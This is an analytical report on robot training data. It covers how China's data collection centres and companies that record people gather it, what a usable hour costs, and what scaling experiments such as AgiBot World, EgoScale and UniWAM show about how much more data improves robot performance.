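Like the welding arm, most of the 5 million industrial robots in the IFR's count probably add almost no training data. According to *工业具身智能操作数据的采集、处理与可信共享* (韦, 费 and colleagues, 2026), public datasets come mostly from laboratories and simulation and differ systematically from factory work. Developers who want industrial recordings therefore tend to make them on purpose. Gasgoo's *Industrial Embodied AI Robot Training Dataset 2.0 Officially Released* (2026) describes one such dataset, which the state institute CAICT built with partners including the Chinese arm maker Estun.

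Among humanoids, those at data collection centres are the clearest case of robots that produce training data. Bernstein estimates that about a fifth of the more than 20,000 humanoids shipped in China in 2025, or roughly 4,000, were sold for data collection. Fewer do production work. Zhu Kai, who runs a large training centre in Beijing, told The Standard that under 5% of the 23,000 humanoids China shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical tasks on a production line. That is fewer than 1,150, well below the 4,000 or so that Counterpoint's breakdown puts in factories and warehouses. Zhu has a reason to stress the shortage of training, but both figures could be right if many of the robots in factories are on trial.

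Even the purpose-built centres produce less than you would expect from their number of robots. CAICT's *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026) finds that they set up similar tasks, have limited real output and share too little of their data. Robot counts also leave out the people who collect data with gloves, handheld grippers and head cameras, so a country could have thousands of these people and very few robots.

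### Who holds the records

Some makers receive very little data from their customers' robots by default. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot, collects reports of faults, falls and app usage, and business customers with the Enterprise version can switch these off. It receives images, audio and detailed 3D scans only if the customer chooses to send them, according to its *Spot Privacy Notice*. A fall report without images can't train a robot model. Unitree seems further removed from its customers' work. The Substack essay *we do the body the customer does*, by thecxevolutionist, quotes a regulatory filing in which the company admits that it "does not fully understand the specific usage scenarios of customers".

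Like Agility, other makers learn from their customers' sites. *The Robot Is Not the Problem* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, treats this as the normal arrangement. In its example, a pipeline inspection robot working in Texas improves the model used by the maker's robots in Alberta, although the Texas customer paid only for the inspection.

The contract usually has to settle which of these happens. *AI in Robotics Key Contract and Legal Risks*, a legal article on Mondaq, advises that it should specify who owns the data a robot generates and whether the seller may train on it. Data protection law can also limit how the data is used. Recordings from a workplace or a home contain faces and voices, and *Data protection and Physical AI*, from the European law firm CMS, raises the question of when a company may reuse such data for training.

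Often no single company has the whole record. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe a typical installation in which one company builds the robot, another supplies the model, a third runs the cloud servers and a fourth installs everything at the customer's site. The customer might have the images, the robot maker the joint readings and the model developer the model version. To assemble D, somebody would have to combine these records and match their timestamps.

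An organisation that buys a robot and steers it itself avoids most of these problems, because it holds the images, the commands and the results. In January 2026 the Wuhan centre and AgiBot completed China's first sale of robot training data between companies, covering thousands of hours, DoNews reported. The sale suggests that the maker does not automatically receive everything its robots record. Foreign laboratories that buy Chinese humanoids likewise keep what they record unless they agree to share it.

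## Who collects robot training data, and how much there is

Most of the training data that companies reported holding in 2026 came from people who wore cameras or carried grippers fitted with sensors, and American companies held about as much of it as Chinese ones. China leads in recordings made by robots, because its local governments have paid for dozens of centres where staff steer robots all day. These recordings are slow and expensive to make. Roughly 500,000 good hours of them exist worldwide, and some developers want 100 million.

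### China's data collection centres

China had at least 30 data collection centres at the end of 2025, according to The Standard. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) repeats a January 2026 count of more than 40, of which only about two dozen were fully operational. By July, 64 were open and another 20 were under construction. Xinhua's figure of more than 70 for the end of June probably uses a looser definition.

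Local governments pay for many of them, and much of the money goes to robot makers. Guangxi's government paid for Liuzhou's humanoids through the $18 million tender that UBTech won. Leju's stock exchange filing, as described in insidecm's newsletter essay *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, shows that the company sold 577 of its Kuavo humanoids in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan. Buyers who wanted the robots for data collection accounted for 45% of that revenue, or about 80 million yuan ($12 million), the price of some 260 robots. The filing lists city industrial development companies and a state research institute among those buyers.

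One of the largest centres, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, covers 10,000 square metres and has full-size replicas of 16 workplaces and homes. Each robot has its own trainer. The district government's *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing* (2025) puts the centre's output at over 6 million "data points" a year. If a data point is a ten-second clip, that would be about 17,000 hours. Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026) reported that another organisation in the city, the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, had more than 120 robots practising in over 30 mock scenes in June. By September it had more than 150 robots.

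A centre initially controls the data it records. The Beijing Innovation Center has published one dataset, RoboMIND, which has over 6 million downloads. It has also delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside clients, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, and aims to build a million-hour dataset. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* reports that clients who order custom recordings may insist on exclusive rights, which stop the seller from offering the same footage to anyone else. If a public centre agreed to such terms, one company would control data that taxpayers had paid for.

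Some customers are unhappy with the data they get. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robot company Unbounded Dynamics, told Yicai that collection centres lack the complexity of real factories and shops. In Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026), Liu Lige, who heads warehouse robots at the retailer JD.com's logistics arm, said that parcels in laboratory recordings mostly have standard shapes, while real warehouses are full of reflective packaging, floppy bags and tangled tape. Several robot companies have therefore set up their own collection teams.

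### A day in Liuzhou

When Reuters visited the Liuzhou centre in April, it had more than 100 humanoid robots and about a dozen trainers steering some of them. The robots were sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee, according to the Daily Observer's version of the story. Since one person steers one robot, nearly nine in ten of the robots must have been idle.

The working robots produced very little usable data, since an experienced trainer needed 50 attempts to record one usable movement and a novice needed 300. If an attempt takes half a minute, including putting the objects back, a trainer can make 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If a usable movement lasts ten seconds, the experienced trainer would record about three minutes of usable data per shift and the novice about half a minute.

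Three staff members told Reuters that the centre depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because it costs a lot to run and its data sells for little. One of them thought the robots might match human speed in two to three years.

X Square Robot, a Shenzhen start-up, sends its robots into homes and said in April that it had trained its models on data from 100 households. One customer, Daniel Wang, paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit to his Beijing flat, according to the technology news site Rest of World. The robot spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing and another hour arranging shoes, while a human housekeeper who came with it did most of the chores. Three folded garments provide very little data, but the data came from a room where no other robot had worked, and Wang's fee covered part of the cost.

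### AgiBot World, a public dataset

Few companies publish their recordings, so public datasets are the best evidence of what robot data contains. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes one of the largest, built by AgiBot, the University of Hong Kong and two Shanghai institutes. The dataset has 1,001,552 recordings, totaling 2,976 hours, of robots doing 217 tasks in 106 scenes.

The team set up a 4,000-square-metre building with copies of homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices, and stocked it with more than 3,000 objects. About 100 AgiBot G1 robots worked there, each with two seven-joint arms, a wheeled base and eight cameras. Operators controlled them with virtual reality controllers or, for tasks that needed individual fingers, with a motion capture system. The computer recorded images and joint positions 30 times a second.

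Before recording a task in bulk, the team made a few trial recordings to check that the task was feasible and to set standards. Annotators later checked every recording against those standards. The team also trained a model on a small batch and ran it on a robot to test the data. In one test, the robot paused for a long time before it moved because the operators had hesitated at the start of their recordings. The team then cut the idle frames and changed its instructions to operators. When an operator dropped something and recovered, the team kept the recording and labelled the error. These recordings make up about 1% of the dataset.

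The paper's figures for recording length are hard to reconcile. Dividing the total hours by the number of recordings gives 10.7 seconds each, but the paper describes most recordings as 30 to 60 seconds long. At 30 seconds each, the dataset would hold about 8,300 hours. The discrepancy affects estimates of Chinese data centres' output, because AgiBot World is the main source for converting their clips into hours.

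DROID, listed in *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), has only 92,000 recordings but covers 564 scenes in 52 real buildings, five times as many scenes as AgiBot World. All of AgiBot World comes from one type of robot, which makes it consistent. But Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that operators still work at different speeds, which makes it harder for a model to learn by imitation.

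AgiBot's licence allows anyone to use the data for non-commercial purposes, so foreign university laboratories can train on it as freely as Chinese ones. The company is now releasing a smaller successor in stages. It says the first release held hundreds of hours of data, mostly from shops and service sites. AGIBOT (2026) describes the September release as 11,430 recordings of 14 tasks. A model controlled the robot in 2,393 of these recordings, and 1,369 of those attempts failed.

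### Recording people instead of robots

Equipping one person to steer a robot costs more than $50,000, according to *AoE* (2026), while a handheld gripper with a camera costs $300 to $800. A company could therefore equip at least 60 people with grippers for the price of one robot station. Yu Chao, whose company Lumos sells a handheld device, said in KrASIA's *This company has built a backpack-style system for robotics data collection* that folding a garment takes 50 seconds and costs 3 to 5 yuan when someone steers a robot, but takes ten seconds and costs under 0.6 yuan with the device. By these figures, an hour of either method costs roughly the same, a little over 200 yuan, if the robot's cost is at the low end of its range. But that hour yields 360 folded garments with the device and 72 with the robot, so comparing datasets by hours alone understates how much the handheld ones contain.

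The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 5 million hours of video of people at work within a year and 10 million within two, plus 1 million hours from robots, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026). It wants 100,000 employees and 500,000 outsiders to take part, so 10 million hours would average about 17 hours each. The phone company China Mobile and the Chinese start-up Daimon Robotics planned a site in Hunan with 1,000 sets of equipment. They expect it to produce a million hours a year at full capacity, or about four hours per set every working day.

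Collectors are paid little. A seamstress interviewed in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) gets 10 yuan an hour on top of her wages for wearing a head camera while she sews. Maniformer, a subsidiary of AgiBot, offers members of the public 20 yuan per hour of accepted recording, rising to 45 for those who record the most in a day. When 易 recorded half an hour of wiping tables, Maniformer accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan. Collectors also rent the equipment, at 19 to 39 yuan a day. According to Yicai Global's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, people who record at home full time earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan ($442 to $590) a month at one company, and the head of another expects the work to move to smaller cities where land and labour are cheaper.

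Wages are much higher in the United States, so American companies hire contractors in India, Vietnam and other developing countries. The humanoid maker Figure also pays members of the public directly. Its Index app, launched in August, had collected 37.5 million clips from 112 countries by October. Figure has not given a total in hours, but the clips would come to 625,000 hours if they averaged a minute each. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that makes no robots, pays ordinary people to wear cameras while they cook, clean and fold clothes. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $250 million in a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*. A promotional article, 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), lists Google DeepMind, Figure, 1X and Dyna among its customers.

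American companies also record data with their own robots, but on a smaller scale than China's centres. Google trained RT-2 on about 130,000 robot recordings, which insidecm converts to only about 390 hours. Tesla employs one person in a motion capture suit for each robot. Many developers also generate practice data in simulators, mostly Nvidia's. The output of a simulator depends on computing power, which wages hardly affect.

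### How many hours exist

The table lists published totals from 2025 and 2026. Adding them up would count some data more than once, because Dyna bought some of its data from Maxinsights and public datasets end up in many companies' collections.

| Holder | Hours | How recorded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxinsights (United States) | 1.5 million in stock, 2 million delivered | Cameras worn by people | 凤凰网 |
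| Maniformer (China) | Over 1 million | Devices worn or held by people | Yicai Global |
| Dyna (United States) | 1 million, for its Dyna-2 model | Partly data from Maxinsights | *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) |
| Nvidia (United States) | Over 400,000, for its GR00T 2 model | Cameras worn by people | 易 |
| Beijing Innovation Center (China) | Nearly 30,000 delivered | Mostly robots | Yicai Global |
| AgiBot World (China) | 2,976 | Robots | *AgiBot World Colosseo* |
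| Fourier ActionNet (China) | About 140 | Robots | *RLDX-1 Technical Report* |

All of these holders are Chinese or American. Their totals may include recordings made in Japan, South Korea or Europe, because an app like Figure's collects from many countries and the company running the app keeps the data. A worker's country is therefore weak evidence of who will train on the recording.

Poe Zhao estimates that the whole sector has 500,000 hours of high-quality data, while an analyst quoted by Bloomberg gave the same number for the leading companies alone. The number makes sense as an estimate of good recordings made by robots, but it would be too low if it included video of people, since Maniformer alone has twice as much. Gasgoo, which also gives 500,000, puts the world's usable "real-machine" data at a few hundred thousand hours. Leading companies probably hold most of that, so the two analysts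 may have been describing the same industry estimate.

The target of 100 million hours is even less certain. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice president of AgiBot who also runs Maniformer, expects that much data to let robots succeed at common tasks 70 to 80% of the time, according to Gasgoo. Yao's company sells robot data, and nobody has tested the prediction. Yao estimates that the text behind leading language models equals about 10 billion hours of speech, over 10,000 times the amount of robot data today.

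Companies that want a robot to do only a few jobs need far less data. Gasgoo gives an estimate of 2,000 to 5,000 hours of data to bring a single skill to a standard customers would accept. At that rate, ten skills would take 20,000 to 50,000 hours, about what the Beijing Innovation Center has already delivered.

### How long 100 million hours would take

A centre that opened in May in Cixi, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang, has 40 robots and can record over 30,000 hours of high-quality data a year, according to Xinhua's *humanoid robot training facility in Cixi, China's Zhejiang* (2026). That is about 750 hours per robot, or three hours per working day. Sixty-four centres like it would record 1.92 million hours a year and take about 52 years to reach 100 million. If the 20 centres under construction recorded at the same rate, it would take about 40 years.

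Cixi is smaller than the best-known centres. If all 64 had 150 robots, as the Beijing one does, they would need 14 years. But the 750 hours is the stated capacity of a centre that had been open for four months, and AgiBot's experience suggests that actual output can be far lower. In June 2025 a reporter watched one AgiBot station, a mock drinks shop, record about 200 clips in a day, or 36 minutes of data at 10.7 seconds per clip. The whole building, with about 100 robots, had recorded just over a million clips in nine months, which insidecm calculates as under seven minutes per robot per day. Robots break down, scenes need rebuilding, and some stations have no staff. At AgiBot's rate, 64 centres with 150 robots each would need nearly a thousand years.

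Collecting 100 million hours in one year would take about 133,000 robots working at Cixi's claimed rate, more than twice the number of humanoids that Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship worldwide in 2026. Recording people would be much easier. The 600,000 participants that JD.com hopes for could do it in 167 hours each, about a month of full-time work.

### What a usable hour costs

For data that a robot records, the two main expenses are the robot and the person steering it. Dividing a year of both by the usable hours gives the cost of one hour:

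c = (P/L + n·w·T) / H

P is the price of the robot, L is its working life in years, n is the number of trainers per robot, w is their hourly wage, T is the hours each trainer works in a year, and H is the usable hours one robot yields in a year.

A robot bought at Leju's average price of 308,100 yuan costs about 102,700 yuan a year if it lasts three years. One trainer working 2,000 hours a year at 23.5 yuan an hour, the middle of the range that insidecm gives, would cost 47,000 yuan a year. The table applies these figures to four rates of output.

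| Rate of output | Usable hours per robot per year | Cost per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cixi, claimed capacity | 750 | 200 yuan ($29) |
| Wuhan | 550 | 270 yuan ($40) |
| AgiBot's drinks station | 150 | 1,000 yuan ($147) |
| AgiBot's whole building | 40 | 3,700 yuan ($550) |

Wuhan's own costs are higher, around 430 yuan, mainly because its robots cost more and the estimate assumed they would last less time. The AgiBot figures would fall by almost two-thirds if its clips really last 30 seconds. None of the costs include rent, labelling or quality checks.

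Robot recordings sell for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, according to 易, so a centre could make money at Wuhan's output but would lose heavily at AgiBot's average. This fits what the Liuzhou staff told Reuters. insidecm concludes that the profit comes from selling robots to the centres, whose public owners bear the risk that the robots stand idle.

At a Chinese centre, halving the robot's price would cut the cost of an hour of data by 34%, while halving wages would cut it by 16%. Raising output from the drinks station's 150 hours to Wuhan's 550 would cut it by 73%.

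Cheap labour gives China a larger cost advantage than cheap robots do. Paying a trainer in the United States $30 an hour would cost about 408,000 yuan a year and make each hour of recording 3.4 times as expensive as in China. Using a robot that costs twice as much, a fair guess for one built without Chinese parts, would make it 1.7 times as expensive. However, an American company could get much of the saving on labour by recording in India or Vietnam.

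Joyful Embodied, a company in Fujian, plans a centre where each robot works 24 hours a day, China Daily reported. Three shifts a day would spread the robot's price over three times as many hours, making wages the larger expense. At the drinks station's hourly output, the cost would fall from 1,000 yuan to about 540 if the robot still lasted three years.

When people record without robots, P falls to the price of a camera or gripper, and preparing the footage is the largest expense. An industry expert quoted by EconoTimes estimated that an hour costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. These recordings sell for as little as 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so sellers at those prices must be doing much less preparation. Capturing 100 million hours would cost about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), and fully preparing them would cost 50 to 70 billion ($7 to 10 billion).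 Better hand-tracking software would reduce that cost far more than cheaper robots would.

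## How much more data improves a robot

More data makes a robot better, but it takes a great deal more to make a visible difference. In the most detailed experiment on recordings made by robots, ten times as much data would raise the average score from 0.58 to about 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Choosing more varied recordings, without adding any, raised the score slightly more. Video of people can also replace most robot recordings, although most models still work better after a few hours of data from the robot itself. The effect of more data is therefore too weak to support the argument for a Chinese lead, and the premise that no other kind of data works as well as robot recordings is mostly false.

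### What a scaling relation is

A scaling relation is a measured formula that links the amount of training data to performance. Researchers train the same model several times on datasets of different sizes, test every version on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. Two shapes are common in robotics. One is a power law, in which the gap g between a robot's score and a perfect score shrinks by the same proportion whenever the data doubles:

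g = b · N⁻ᵃ

N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit. If a is 0.08, doubling N multiplies the gap by 0.95. The other shape is log-linear, in which the model's error L in predicting movements falls by the same amount with every doubling:

L = c − d · ln D

Here D is the hours of data, ln is the natural logarithm, and c and d are constants.

Both formulas depend on the ratio between the sizes of two datasets, not on the difference. A country with 55,000 hours of data has a large advantage over a rival with 5,000, but the same 50,000-hour lead would give almost no advantage if the two had 5,050,000 and 5,000,000 hours.

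### The AgiBot World experiment

Shi and colleagues, a team from AgiBot and several universities, measured how much pretraining on robot demonstrations helps. They pretrained separate copies of one model, GO-1, on 100,000, 250,000 and one million demonstrations from the AgiBot World dataset, and left another copy without this pretraining. They then trained every copy on the same demonstrations of four test tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

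A real robot attempted each of the four tasks ten times in a familiar setting, ten times with new objects and surroundings, and ten times with visual distractions, for a total of 120 attempts per copy. The team gave each step of an attempt 1, 0.5 or 0 points and averaged them, so a robot could earn a moderate score without ever completing a task.

| Pretraining demonstrations | Average score | Gain per doubling since the row above |
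|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | |
| 250,000 | 0.53 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 0.025 |

Increasing the data from 100,000 to 250,000 demonstrations, or 1.32 doublings, added 0.06, which is 0.045 per doubling. Increasing it from 250,000 to a million, or two doublings, added only 0.05, which is 0.025 per doubling.

### What a tenfold lead would buy

Suppose one country has ten million such demonstrations and another has one million. Ten times the data is 3.32 doublings. If the last measured rate held, the lead would be worth

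3.32 × 0.025 ≈ 0.08

and the two countries' robots would score 0.66 and 0.58. The power law that Shi and colleagues fitted, g = 1.24 · N^−0.08, also gives about 0.66 for ten million demonstrations. By that formula, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score would take nearly 6,000 times as much data.

This projection is rough. The paper gives standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04 for similar averages, so the last gain of 0.05 is about as large as its uncertainty. The true gain per doubling could be anywhere from close to zero to 0.05, so a tenfold lead could add between roughly zero and 0.17. The largest run also made 50% more passes over its data than the smaller ones, so some of its gain may come from extra training. The near-perfect fit (a correlation of −0.99) rests on only four points, and the team had to choose where to put one of them. A power law can't include a model with no pretraining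 data, so they entered that model's number of fine-tuning demonstrations instead.

Yao Maoqing, the AgiBot executive who expects 100 million hours of data to let robots succeed at common tasks 70 to 80% of the time, is one of the paper's authors. Extending the fitted curve to 100 million hours gives a score of about 0.8, so Yao's forecast may come from a similar calculation. If so, it would mean extrapolating to more than 10,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment.

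### Variety and cleaner recordings

Shi and colleagues also built three pretraining sets of equal size, each a tenth of AgiBot World. The first came from a tenth of the scenes and led to an average score of 0.33. The second contained only the tasks most relevant to the test and led to 0.36. The third took a tenth of the recordings of every task and led to 0.46, although only 59% of it showed the skills that the test required, compared with 71% of the relevant-tasks set. The 0.10 difference between those two sets is larger than the projected gain from a tenfold lead in data. When the team changed the objects or surroundings, variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills.

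Cleaning the recordings raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, nearly what 2.5 times as much pretraining data had achieved. Two operators may move a cup along the same path at different speeds, so the same images are paired with two different correct movements. The team trained a small network to predict the usual speed from the images, then stretched or compressed each recording to match, leaving the path unchanged. When the team corrected only the demonstrations of the test tasks, 60 corrected demonstrations beat 120 uncorrected ones. The method would not suit table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

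A different training method can also get more out of low-quality recordings, which developers usually throw away because they make models worse. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from using such recordings, which made up 30% of the data.

Pretraining on data from a single type of robot seems to be enough for a model to adapt to other robots. The team compared a model pretrained only on AgiBot's robot with the same kind of model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of 2.4 million recordings from 22 types of robot. After both had trained on demonstrations from another Chinese robot, the Cobot Magic, the AgiBot-trained model scored 0.43 on that robot and the other scored 0.38. In a simulated test with a Franka arm, which Open X-Embodiment already included, the AgiBot-trained model was slightly worse with 125 new demonstrations per task, equal with 250, and better with more.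 A laboratory that uses other robots can therefore benefit from AgiBot's public data, which weakens any advantage the maker might have expected from recording on its own machines.

### Why precise tasks need far more data

Factories often need parts placed to within a millimetre or two. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations such work takes. They ran more than 100 training runs in a simulator with three tasks, including pushing a square peg into a square hole. P is the clearance between peg and hole in millimetres, and N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate:

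log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

The constant c is the tightest clearance the system can approach however much data it has. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit and N grows faster still. For the peg task, c was 2.35 mm, and for a 90% success rate m was 28.62 and n was 7.42. The paper writes only "log", but its two tables of fitted numbers agree with each other only if the logarithm has base 2. These figures follow from the formula:

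| Clearance | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 300,000 |
| 4 mm | about 28 million |

The team trained on datasets of around 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the lower rows are extrapolations. Still, they show how little a lead in data would help with tight tolerances. By the formula, if one country had mastered a 7 mm tolerance, a rival with ten times as much data could manage about 5.4 mm.

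Better equipment and clearer demonstrations lowered the limit itself, c. Without a camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that paused at the hole to realign the peg and succeeded 98% of the time at 5 mm. Xu and colleagues replaced it with one that pushed the peg straight in. The new program succeeded only half the time, and they trained the model only on its successes. That lowered c to 1.27 mm, probably because the training data no longer paired similar images with two different actions, realigning and pushing.

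In simulated tests of rolling a ball to a target, a larger network improved predictably with more data, but a small one did not. Anyone who measures the value of data with too small a model may therefore conclude that data hardly matters. These results all come from simulation, and nobody has yet checked the formula on physical robots.

### The largest company datasets

The American start-up Generalist has published some of the largest figures. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, about as much as the Cixi centre expects to record in four months.

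The company found a power law between the amount of pretraining data and the error in predicting movements on new tasks, with improvement on all 16 groups of tasks it tried. In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also raised the success rate. Models with 1 billion adjustable weights stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The text doesn't give the power law's exponent, so outsiders can't calculate how much doubling the data would reduce the error.

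Generalist also says that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence for this is thin. It compared models pretrained on eight different datasets, and their prediction errors on each group of test tasks differ by less than 5%. The post also does not give the datasets' sizes.

Its next model, GEN-1, came out in April 2026 and was trained on half a million hours of data. According to Generalist, the base versions of both models used no robot data, only recordings people made with cheap devices they wore or held while they worked. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi similarly trained *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* on more than 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers.

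On tasks such as folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, a model without pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average, GEN-0 64% and GEN-1 99%. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task. It was trained on less than twice as much data as GEN-0, which is unlikely to explain the rise from 64% to 99%. GEN-1 also learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, received corrections from people and used a new method to choose its movements. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence that data helps, since it compares a model with pretraining to one without.

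GEN-1.5 followed in August. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip. The model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Generalist chose and ran these tests. If the results hold up elsewhere, a customer could teach a robot a simple job in minutes, and most of the data's value would lie in the large general dataset behind the model, which came from people.

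### Learning from video of people

Video from cameras that people wear is the cheapest large source of movement data. EgoScale, by Zheng and colleagues, tested how much it helps by pretraining models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of it. The full set covers 9,869 scenes, 6,015 tasks and over 43,000 objects. Each model then received 100 demonstrations per task from the test robot (20 for rolling a shirt). The robot had two hands with 22 joints each. The tasks were hard and included sorting single cards from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe.

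The average score, which again included credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of data to 0.71 with 20,000. That is about 0.095 per doubling of the data, nearly four times the last rate in the AgiBot experiment. The gains showed no sign of slowing. Models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours began to memorise their data, while those with 10,000 or more kept improving throughout training.

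The error on human videos that the model had not seen followed the log-linear form almost exactly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. The values are sensible if D is in thousands of hours. Even then, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the straight line has to bend before that.

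Training on human video alone did better on most tasks than training only on a small matched set of 50 human hours and 4 robot hours. Combining both worked best. The combination also let the robot learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It folded a shirt with 88% success and unscrewed water bottles with 55%, while models that lacked either dataset failed. On Unitree's G1, which has a shorter arm and three-fingered hands, pretraining on human video added over 30 percentage points.

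Dyna, another American company, pretrained its Dyna-2 model on up to a million hours of human video. According to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the model scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks after pretraining on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, followed by training on robot data. The three tenfold increases added 8, 17 and 8 points. Dyna Robotics (2026) describes this as smooth and predictable improvement without plateaus, but the last gain was about half the one before. Individual tasks can improve much less smoothly. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% with a million.

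### What an hour of human video is worth

*UniWAM* (2026), from a team led by researchers in Guangzhou, directly compares robot data with first-person human video. Its model has one part that understands language and images, one that predicts the next video frames, and one that chooses movements. The team trained it on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without a similar amount of human video. All the data came from published datasets.

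The average score on RoboTwin, a simulated test with altered backgrounds, heights and clutter, rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with 5,000, or about 0.074 per doubling. Human video made the model worse below about 1,000 hours and better above that. The team suggests that the visible differences between human hands and robot arms hinder learning when there is little data, and that with more data the model can learn what both have in common.

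In the largest runs, an hour of human video was worth roughly as much as a little over half an hour of robot data. Robot data alone gave 62.8% success in altered scenes, and adding 5,072 hours of human video raised this to 67.6%, a gain of 4.8 points. At 7.4 points per doubling of robot data, the same gain would have taken about 2,800 more hours of robot data. If the later doublings brought less than the average, as in the AgiBot experiment, each hour of human video was worth more than this estimate. Below 1,000 hours, adding human video lowered the success rate.

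Human video costs 100 to 200 yuan an hour in China, so the equivalent of one robot hour would cost about 180 to 360 yuan, compared with 300 to 1,000 yuan for teleoperation. But human video is no longer cheaper if the buyer also has to pay for preparing the footage, which one industry expert estimates at 500 to 700 yuan an hour.

No study measures how much human data can replace a given amount of robot data at other scales, and robot data has more than one use. People can supply nearly all the data for general practice, as GEN-1 and EgoScale show. But a few hours of robot data help fit a model to a particular robot in a way that thousands of hours of human video don't, because the video contains no record of that robot's joints.

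The studies also differ in how much a tenfold increase in data improved results. The last column shows each study's total gain divided by the number of tenfold increases it covered.

| Study | Data | Range | Score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Robot demonstrations | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.11 |
| *UniWAM* | Robot hours | 250 to 5,000 | 0.35 to 0.67 | 0.25 |
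| Zheng and colleagues | Human video, hours | 1,000 to 20,000 | 0.30 to 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Dyna-2, as reported by topicqueue | Human video, hours | 1,000 to 1 million | 0.20 to 0.53 | 0.11 |

Some of this spread comes from differences between the tests. Variety in the data probably explains some of the rest, since AgiBot World comes from 106 scenes and EgoScale's video comes from nearly a hundred times as many. A model learns less from another hour in the same mock kitchen than from an hour in a new one. This is a disadvantage for China's data collection centres, many of which set up similar tasks.

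### Simulation and generated video

Simulated practice costs little once someone has built the scene, but a model that learns only from clean scenes may fail in altered ones. The UniWAM paper compares published models that learned 50 RoboTwin tasks from clean simulated demonstrations. π0.5 succeeded 70.7% of the time in clean scenes and 46.0% in altered ones. FastWAM, a model built on a video generator, fell from 70.2% to 1.2%. UniWAM fell from 75.1% to 68.3%, and the paper attributes this smaller drop to the model's pretraining and its ability to reason about the scene.

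Simulation can help even a model pretrained without simulated data. Generalist gave one such model, GEN-1.5, a single demonstration recorded in a simulator, and a real robot then did the task with new objects in new positions. So for some tasks, a demonstration recorded at a computer could replace one on a physical robot. Simulation can also correct other data, such as hand movements taken from human video. There is much weaker evidence that simulated data could replace most real data.

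Models that predict video learn from film how objects move, then need only a little robot data to connect what they learned to a robot arm. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes one trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, most of it without a record of movements. The team had the model work out its own labels for the changes between frames, then trained it on a small amount of data from the target robot. It can predict what that robot's cameras would see after a given movement, at nearly 11 frames a second.

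*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) uses a video generator, DreamZero, to control the robot directly. Ten to twenty minutes of plain video of people or other robots doing tasks improved its performance on tasks it had not practised by more than 42% relative to its earlier score. Thirty minutes of unstructured practice data was enough to adapt it to a new robot. In both cases, most of the knowledge came from video that robots had not recorded.

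### Engineering instead of data

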